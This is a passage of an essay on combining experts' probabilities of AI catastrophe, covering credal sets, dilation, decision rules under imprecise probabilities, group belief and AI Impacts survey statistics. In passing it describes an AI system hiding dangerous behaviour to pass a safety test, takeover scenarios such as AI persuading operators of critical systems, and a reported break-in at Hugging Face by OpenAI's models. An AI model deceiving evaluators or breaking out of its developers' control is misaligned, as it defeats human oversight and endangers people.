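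Elkin and Wheeler use an example from David Christensen to defend staying within the range of the experts' probabilities. A doctor who is 97% sure of a dose hears that a colleague is 96% sure of it, and becomes more than 97% sure. Elkin and Wheeler call this unreasonable, because the colleague thinks an error is slightly more likely than the doctor does. But if the two doctors worked out the dose separately, their agreement is evidence that neither made a mistake, and the first doctor is right to become more confident. The argument for the range therefore works best when the experts have the same evidence and are likely to make the same mistakes.

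### Should the set include the averages?

The choice between the bare list and the hull matters when the experts have opinions about several events. In another example of Elkin and Wheeler's, two meteorologists disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin, but both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather:

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meteorologist | 20% | 40% | 8% |
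| Second meteorologist | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| Their equal-weight mean | 40% | 47.5% | 20.5% |

Someone who adopts the mean raises their probability of rain from 47.5% to about 51% after seeing the coin land heads. Elkin and Wheeler point out that this person should be willing to pay to see the toss before forecasting the weather, which both meteorologists would think absurd.

The two events are independent under both original opinions, but not under this mean or any other mixture of those opinions. The hull includes all these mixtures, while the bare list contains only the original opinions. This is the main reason Elkin and Pettigrew favour the bare list, which satisfies every requirement they consider. Elkin and Wheeler allow convex sets but don't require them.

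Levi did insist on including weighted averages. He thought that someone who suspends judgment between two opinions should not rule out possible compromises in advance, and weighted averages look like compromises. Stewart and Ojea Quintana add that the hull keeps a weaker form of independence. Its range for rain is 40% to 55% both before and after the coin lands heads, although most of its individual members move within that range.

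An analyst who publishes only the lowest and highest probabilities leaves out whether the experts agree about independence. Suppose two more meteorologists join, with the same credences in heads and in rain as the first two. One thinks rain is likelier if the coin lands heads, and the other thinks it is less likely. The ranges for heads, for rain, for both together and for rain given heads all stay the same, even though the group no longer agrees that the coin is irrelevant to rain.

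Experts who agree that two events are independent should sometimes give up that belief when they discover that they disagree about the events' probabilities. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns with identical contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One person is sure that the balls are mostly red, and the other is sure that they are mostly white, so each thinks that a draw from the first urn reveals nothing about the second. But for someone who trusts both people equally, drawing a red ball from the first urn should raise the probability of drawing red from the second from 50% to 98%.

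Experts on AI risk seem more like the people with the urns than like the meteorologists, because one thing going wrong is a reason to take the pessimists more seriously about the next. The hull reflects this because it includes weighted averages of the experts' probabilities, which the bare list leaves out.

### A range that excludes almost nothing

One objection to reporting a range is that one as wide as 0.1% to 90% is nearly useless. The answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey give an even less useful range, from 0% to 100%. The statistician Robert Nau objected to combining opinions into ever larger sets, arguing that a bigger panel should at least sometimes give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that this depends on the purpose of the set. They argue that people looking for common ground should expect to find less of it as more people join, and should reduce their uncertainty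 by gathering evidence rather than by averaging.

How well this reply works depends on how quickly evidence can narrow the range. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) describe cases in which evidence shrinks a set of probabilities towards a single one. The five-expert panel would need extremely strong evidence. If all the experts interpret it in the same way, the gaps between their log-odds stay the same, so the range in percentage points narrows only when the evidence pushes everyone close to 0% or close to 100%. Raising the lowest expert to 95% would require evidence about 19,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. No amount of such evidence can narrow a set that includes both 0% and 100%, because Bayes' rule never moves anyone away from complete certainty.

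A related problem is that the two most extreme experts determine the width of the range. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert with unsupported views who knows how the group forms its range. This expert can stretch it to something like 1% to 99% by submitting a number close to 0% or 100%, and the group cannot give that number less weight.

The set also ignores how many people hold each view. This helps when a sixth expert merely repeats the fifth expert's 90%, because the set doesn't change. But a panel in which 999 people say 1% and one says 90% produces the same set as one split evenly between those figures. Elkin and Wheeler themselves suggest that when nine peers agree and a tenth does not, the tenth may have to admit a mistake.

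Ranges are also hard to test for forecasting accuracy. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, several impossibility theorems show that no accuracy score for sets of probabilities can have the main virtue of a proper scoring rule. Under any such score, some sets will do worse than an alternative even when judged by their own probabilities. A comparison like the ones on Metaculus questions would therefore need a new kind of score, which nobody has fully worked out yet.

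### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose two experts both put catastrophe at 20%, and both think an AI system has an even chance of passing a safety test. They disagree about what the result would mean:

| Credence in catastrophe | If the system passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 30% |
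| Second expert | 30% | 10% |

The first expert finds a pass reassuring. The second thinks a dangerous system would be good at hiding its behaviour and therefore more likely to pass. Both experts give 20% before the test, so their credal set contains only that value. Afterwards it runs from 10% to 30%, whether the system passes or fails. This seems right, because the test has exposed a disagreement that their matching estimates had concealed. The mean of their estimates would stay at 20% and would not show this disagreement.

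Other cases look stranger, because new information turns an agreed probability into a wide range. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a bill has passed and another gives 90%. A clerk who knows the result privately tosses a fair coin. He reports a match if the coin landed heads and the bill passed, or if it landed tails and the bill failed. Otherwise he reports a mismatch. Before the report, both experts give heads 50%. If he reports a match, each expert's probability of heads becomes their probability that the bill passed, which is 10% for the first and 90% for the second. If he reports a mismatch, it becomes 90% for the first and 10% for the second. Either way, the group's probability that a fair coin landed heads goes from exactly 50% to a range from 10% to 90%.

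Critics think this shows a flaw in credal sets. Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote *Learning from Others*) defends them against the objection in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty. One good reply is that the clerk's report links the coin to the bill, so nobody should still treat the toss as an ordinary one. Dilation can't occur if every member of the set treats the report as independent of the coin, and here neither expert does.

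The wide range still creates a practical problem. Before hearing the clerk's report, a cautious person might pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. She might then refuse the same ticket after either report, because the probability of heads might now be only 10%. She can foresee this, so she has a reason to avoid hearing a free report. Someone who has a single coherent credence and maximizes expected value never expects to lose by hearing free information before she decides.

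### Trimming the set or limiting the weights

An analyst can make the range more useful by dropping extreme answers. Without the highest and lowest answers, the panel's range is 1% to 20%. This works quite well for a single yes-or-no question, because shared evidence doesn't change the order of the experts' probabilities. The analyst therefore drops the same people before and after an update.

With three or more outcomes, trimming has the same problems as the median and the trimmed mean. If the analyst drops the highest and lowest answers for each outcome separately, the remaining figures may not fit any coherent set of probabilities. If she drops whole people instead, the range for extinction may depend on what someone said about disempowerment, which violates eventwise independence.

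She could also keep all five experts and limit their weights. If each expert must get between 10% and 30% of the weight, the possible linear pools run from 12.3% to 34.1%. This range is far more informative than 0.1% to 90%, and no single expert can widen it very much. But this method isn't externally Bayesian, because updating changes the weights and can push one outside the limits. The limits are also her own choice, and limits of 5% and 40% would give a wider range.

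### Deciding whether to pay for a precaution

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government can prevent it for certain by spending 10. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. A minister who relies on the panel's mean of 23.2% should pay, but one who relies on the median of 5% or the geometric mean of odds of 6.1% should not. The credal set contains figures on both sides of 10%, so it doesn't by itself determine whether the government should pay. It would do so only if the threshold were below 0.1% or above 90%.

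To choose, the minister needs a decision rule for sets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three rules, all of which amount to maximizing expected utility when the set has only one member. The differences are easier to see with a third option, a half measure that costs 6 and halves the damage. The table gives the expected loss from each option:

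| Credence in catastrophe | Do nothing | Half measure | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 6.05 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 90% | 90 | 51 | 10 |

Maximality is the most permissive of the three rules. As the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains, it forbids an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in the set. It permits the half measure because doing nothing is better than the half measure at 5% but worse at 20%, and the full precaution is better at 20% but worse at 5%. It also permits the other two options, since each is best at one of those probabilities.

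Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best according to at least one member of the set. Doing nothing is best below 10% and the full precaution is best above 10%, so the minister may choose either. The half measure is never best, so she may not choose it.

Under E-admissibility, it can also matter whether the set includes the averages. If the half measure cost 4 instead of 6, it would be the best option for probabilities between 8% and 12%. None of the five experts has a credence in that interval, so E-admissibility would still rule out the half measure if applied to the bare list, but would permit it if applied to the hull.

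Under maximin expected utility, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, the minister compares the worst expected result of each option and chooses the least bad. The worst expected loss is 90 for doing nothing, 51 for the half measure and 10 for the full precaution, so she should choose the full precaution. The rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends only on the expert at 90%. In a survey of a thousand people, one answer above 10% would justify this precaution under this rule, even if everyone else said zero. But the rule doesn't always favour precautions. If a ban on some technology would do great harm unless a catastrophe was coming, the expert at 0.1% would determine the ban's worst expected result.

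If the experts agree about how good or bad the outcomes are, all three rules respect their unanimous preferences, but a single-number rule may not. The two experts who divided catastrophe differently between extinction and disempowerment agreed on a total of 20%. Every member of their credal set also gives catastrophe 20%, but logarithmic pooling gave 9.8%, so a minister who used the pooled figure would reject a precaution that both experts think worthwhile. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that linear pools are the only single-number rules that always avoid this problem when the experts share the same values.

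A decision-maker can miss a certain gain by applying these rules to one choice at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga devised an example with two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose the credal set for the event runs from 0.1% to 90%. At 90% the first bet has an expected loss of $7.50, and at 0.1% the second has an expected loss of almost $10. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit a person to turn down the first bet and then the second, and maximin requires her to do so if she considers each bet separately.

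She can avoid this by choosing one member of the set and using it for every decision. She will then refuse the first bet only if her probability is above 60% and the second only if it is below 40%, so she will never refuse both. But every member of the hull is a linear pool, so she still has to choose weights for the experts. In the minister's case, choosing a member above or below 10% is the same as deciding whether to pay for the precaution.

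## Whose belief is the average, if anyone's?

None of the five experts on the panel thinks the probability of catastrophe is 23.2%. That figure could still be the credence of the panel as a group, the credence an outsider should adopt after hearing the five answers, a summary of the experts' evidence, or only a statistic about their answers.

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that people pool opinions for different purposes, such as briefing a policymaker, checking a group's track record, revising their own opinions, deciding on the group's behalf or holding the group liable for what it did. A figure that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

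### When a group has a belief of its own

People often attribute beliefs to groups, as when they say that a central bank expects inflation to fall. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. According to Raimo Tuomela, the members who act on the group's behalf must jointly accept the claim. According to Margaret Gilbert, all the members must be jointly committed to believing it as a body, a commitment they can end only together. On both accounts, a group can believe something that no member privately believes. If a committee agrees to put 20% in its report, it is committed to 20% even if every member would have written a different number alone. Elkin and Pettigrew call such a figure a compromise, which members use to reason and decide together but need not adopt themselves.

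A negotiated figure of this kind is the best case for treating an average as a group's credence. AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents answered separately, were not asked to accept the result, and have no decisions to make as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, comes closer. Its 339 experts answer questions every month, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. But like the survey respondents, they submit individual forecasts. To have a credence in Gilbert's sense, they would have to agree to accept the pooled figures as the group's.

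On less demanding, deflationary accounts, a group's belief is only an aggregate of its members' beliefs, so even a group of strangers can have a belief. Alvin Goldman imagines 100 museum guards, of whom 20 have good reason to believe that Albert is planning a theft, another 20 that Bernard is, and another 20 that Cecil is. Sixty guards therefore believe that some guard is planning a theft, and Goldman concludes that the group is justified in believing it. Jennifer Lackey objects that, by the same majority standard, the group also believes that Albert is innocent, that Bernard is innocent and that Cecil is innocent.

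Averaging credences removes the contradiction. Suppose each of the 60 is certain that their suspect is the only thief, and the other 40 are certain there is no thief. The linear pool assigns a 20% probability to each suspect being the thief and 60% to there being a thief, which is coherent. But that 60% is the sum of the probabilities for the three suspects, and for each suspect, 80 of the 100 guards are certain that person is not the thief.

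An average risk estimate can have the same weakness. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes forecasters' explanations from the 2022 tournament. In one, AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who operate them. In another, AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. Two forecasters could both say 10%, each because of a different one of these scenarios, and each find the other's scenario absurd.

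Lackey's own account lies between the two camps. It requires that a significant share of the members who act for the group have justified beliefs, that the grounds for those beliefs fit together, and that full disclosure and discussion of the evidence not undermine the result. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest a version of the last condition for credences, which leads them to external Bayesianity. The arithmetic mean fails that requirement. Under that version, even a close-knit panel could not be sure that its mean was a justified group credence.

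### Agreement for opposite reasons

A group that acts together needs values as well as probabilities, and its members may differ in both. An ideal Bayesian assigns one probability to each event and one value to each outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't always choose this way if it pools probabilities and values separately, respects every preference that all its members share, and lets no single member dictate. Philippe Mongin proved related results in 1995.

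Two people are enough to show the conflict. Suppose Ann gives a serious AI accident by 2030 a probability of 5%, and Ben gives it 60%. By a theorem that goes back to John Harsanyi, a group that maximizes expected value and follows its members' shared preferences must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' own expected values. Now suppose someone promises to donate to Ann's favourite charity, which Ben doesn't care about, if the accident happens. Only Ann's expected value changes, so the promise is worth 5% as much to the group as a guaranteed donation, and the group must treat the accident as 5% likely. But a similar promise to Ben's favourite charity is worth 60% as much as a guaranteed donation, so the group must treat the same accident as 60% likely. No single probability fits both promises, so the group has to ignore Ann, ignore Ben, or sometimes overrule a preference they share.

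Overruling a shared preference can be sensible, because people may agree on an action for opposite reasons. Suppose a proposed law would make the rules for AI companies depend on one safety test. If the test finds danger, strict rules follow, and otherwise the government drops its existing rules. A sceptic who wants no rules is 90% sure the test will find nothing. A worried researcher who wants strict rules is 90% sure it will find danger. Compared with having no such law, they value the outcomes as follows:

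| | Test finds danger | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | −20 | +10 |
| Worried researcher | +10 | −20 |

Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7, so both support the law. Yet whatever the test finds, one of them gains 10 and the other loses 20. If they agreed on the probability of danger, at least one of them would oppose the law, whatever that probability was. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

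A group can pool its members' beliefs again if it doesn't have to respect spurious agreement. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that the group can use a linear pool of those beliefs and a weighted sum of the members' values if shared preferences bind it only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. Even then, a risk estimate alone would not determine what the group should do. Two researchers who both put the risk at 18.3% might disagree completely about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

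### Medians that nobody could hold

If a group or an outsider adopts the average as a credence, it must be coherent with their other credences. Linear pooling of complete opinions always produces coherent credences, but taking the median for each of several outcomes often doesn't.

For the three experts who each gave 80% to a different outcome, the median for each outcome was 10%, and the medians summed to only 30%. Someone who adopted these medians as her credences would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a given outcome occurs. If she sold one ticket on each outcome, she would take in 30 cents and pay out a dollar whatever happened.

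The problem can arise in AI Impacts' survey. One question asks respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact from advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", as Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* shows. Each respondent's five answers should sum to 100%, and so should the five means, but the five medians don't have to. The medians therefore can't be read as a single forecast.

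Medians for conditional questions don't have to fit together either. Three invented experts could produce the Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2% for slow AI progress and 10% for rapid progress:

| | Rapid progress | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Second expert | 50% | 0.5% | 4% | 2.25% |
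| Third expert | 90% | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Combining the first three medians gives an overall probability of 6%, more than twice the median of the experts' own overall probabilities. If every expert thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the two conditional medians imply only that the overall median lies between 2% and 10%.

Taking means instead doesn't remove the problem. The mean probability of rapid progress is 50%, and the mean probability of catastrophe is 18% given rapid progress and 4.2% without it. These combine to an overall probability of 11.1%, but the mean of the experts' overall probabilities is 14%. A linear pool of the experts' complete opinions also gives 14%, but its probability of catastrophe given rapid progress is 26%, not 18%. The third expert counts for more in that figure because she thinks rapid progress is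 much more likely than the others do.

The median of the experts' ratios can also differ from the ratio of their medians. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated what share of the total risk of global catastrophe each expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares, which was 67% in the rapid-progress scenario. Dividing the median for an AI catastrophe (10%) by the median for a catastrophe from any cause (15%) happens to give the same answer. The institute's claim that rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five seems to come from dividing one median by another, which is less reliable.

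### A percentage that measured something else

All these medians and means are correct as statistics about the answers. This is true even of the incoherent medians, just as a group's median height and median weight are both correct even if nobody in the group has both. But readers still need an accurate account of what people were asked, and the Forecasting Research Institute once gave an inaccurate one.

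The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The 23% was therefore the experts' average prediction of the share of the panel that would choose "rapid". As one reader pointed out, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving him a 55% chance of winning.

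The average predicted share for a scenario can be very different from the probability that it will be the most popular choice. Suppose every panelist had been certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% the scenario in between. The average for "rapid" would have been 23%, yet every panelist would have given it no chance of being the most popular choice. After readers objected, the institute rewrote the sentence to describe the predicted shares.

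### What an outsider would have to assume

An outsider could coherently adopt either the survey's median of 10% or its mean of 18.3% as her own credence, because any probability is coherent for a single yes-or-no question. This is reasonable only if she believes that catastrophe is about that likely given that the survey produced that figure. Whether she should believe that depends on whether the experts know things she doesn't, whether their errors tend to cancel out, and whether the respondents were a fair selection of the people worth asking. It also depends on the pooling rule, because the same answers can't justify both 10% and 18.3%.

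A reader can test how far she trusts the figure by looking at how it changed between AI Impacts' last two surveys. If she had adopted the median of 5% in 2023 and then 10% in 2024, she would have more than doubled her odds of catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, that is the right response to evidence 2.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A reader who adopted the means, 16.2% and then 18.3%, would have raised her odds by only 16%, and like the first reader, she would not have learned what the evidence was.

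Hanania thinks that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but concludes from the spread of the 2024 answers that AI researchers "can't agree on anything". An outsider who has to act still needs an opinion. She might reasonably begin with the linear pool, because she can't tell which expert is right, and then adjust it for what she knows about the panel. The resulting credence would be her own, and she couldn't defend it by claiming that the researchers believe it.

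### Critics who see no evidence in the numbers

If experts' credences reflect evidence, their average might summarize it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on enough evidence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a reliable model. Car insurers use past accidents. For asteroids, scientists have both, since they can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones and estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted model, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Averaging the estimates doesn't help if the forecasters share biases.

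They object to basing public policy on such forecasts, not to using them in academic work, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. Their reason is that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes those people an explanation they could accept. A forecast that fails this test can still be someone's reasonable credence.

Shendruk (2026) goes further in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into "a single baseless number". She calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. Her newsletter article responds to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade, although she gives his deadline as 2030.

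Both criticisms are right that averaging can't create evidence, though it can cancel out random errors in how people judge the evidence they have. But the absence of past extinctions doesn't mean there is no evidence. Experts can examine arguments about how AI systems behave and test the systems themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, two years after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, was evidence about how well developers control their systems. Such evidence bears on the risk of catastrophe, but there is no agreed way to turn it into a percentage.

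Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under the log score, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, of which about 1,000 would have true probabilities below 1%. That is still far more than any record of comparable questions about AI. This is a strong argument against using track records to choose between 1% and one in a million, but a weaker one against using them to choose between 5% and 25%, which takes far fewer questions.

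Another of their arguments is weaker. They suggest that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind will rationally report its higher end, because the log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens. But under any proper scoring rule, someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by reporting about 0.5%. That is near the top of her range on a log scale, but it is also her correct credence by the law of total probability, so the score gives her no reason to exaggerate.

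The unreliability of the figures doesn't show that the risk is low, either. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, nobody can confidently call them unnecessary. He would prefer policies compatible with a range of estimates.

### What many worried researchers can show

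Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends the surveys without relying on the exact average. She said that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). In her reply to critics on the AI Impacts blog, she says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, but the survey answers show that it is false.

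This defence uses the answers as a statistic about researchers, which is their safest use. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance (51% in 2024) doesn't depend on whether we use the mean or the median, and a few extreme answers can't change it much.

One objection is that people who type 5% or 10% may mean something far smaller. Grace replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. She suspects that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with such fractions wouldn't affect the median and would barely change the mean. Her reply works for people who have a definite number in mind, but less well for those who don't. The sharp fall in the college graduates' median in the tournament organizers' follow-up survey suggests that such people exist.

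The question covered both extinction and disempowerment, and Grace also concedes that the survey can't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers seem to worry more about such outcomes. It would therefore be misleading to summarize the result as "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction."

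Inferring what is true of AI from what researchers believe requires a further assumption about how their beliefs depend on the quality of the arguments. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that about half of researchers would give such answers if the arguments for danger were serious, and only a 10% chance if the arguments were plainly bad. After seeing the survey, she should multiply her odds that the arguments are serious by six, which would take her from even odds to about 86%. But serious arguments can still be wrong, so this 86% is not a probability of catastrophe. And if she thinks researchers would be just as worried whether the arguments were good or bad, perhaps because people who expect AI to change the world are the ones who study it, she learns nothing about the arguments from the survey.

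Grace and one of her critics, Dietterich, recommend much the same next step. Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that useful answers would require funding research to assess each risk and benefit carefully. Grace calls the survey's figures rough estimates and thinks that urgently doing more dedicated analysis is often better than acting on the exact numbers.
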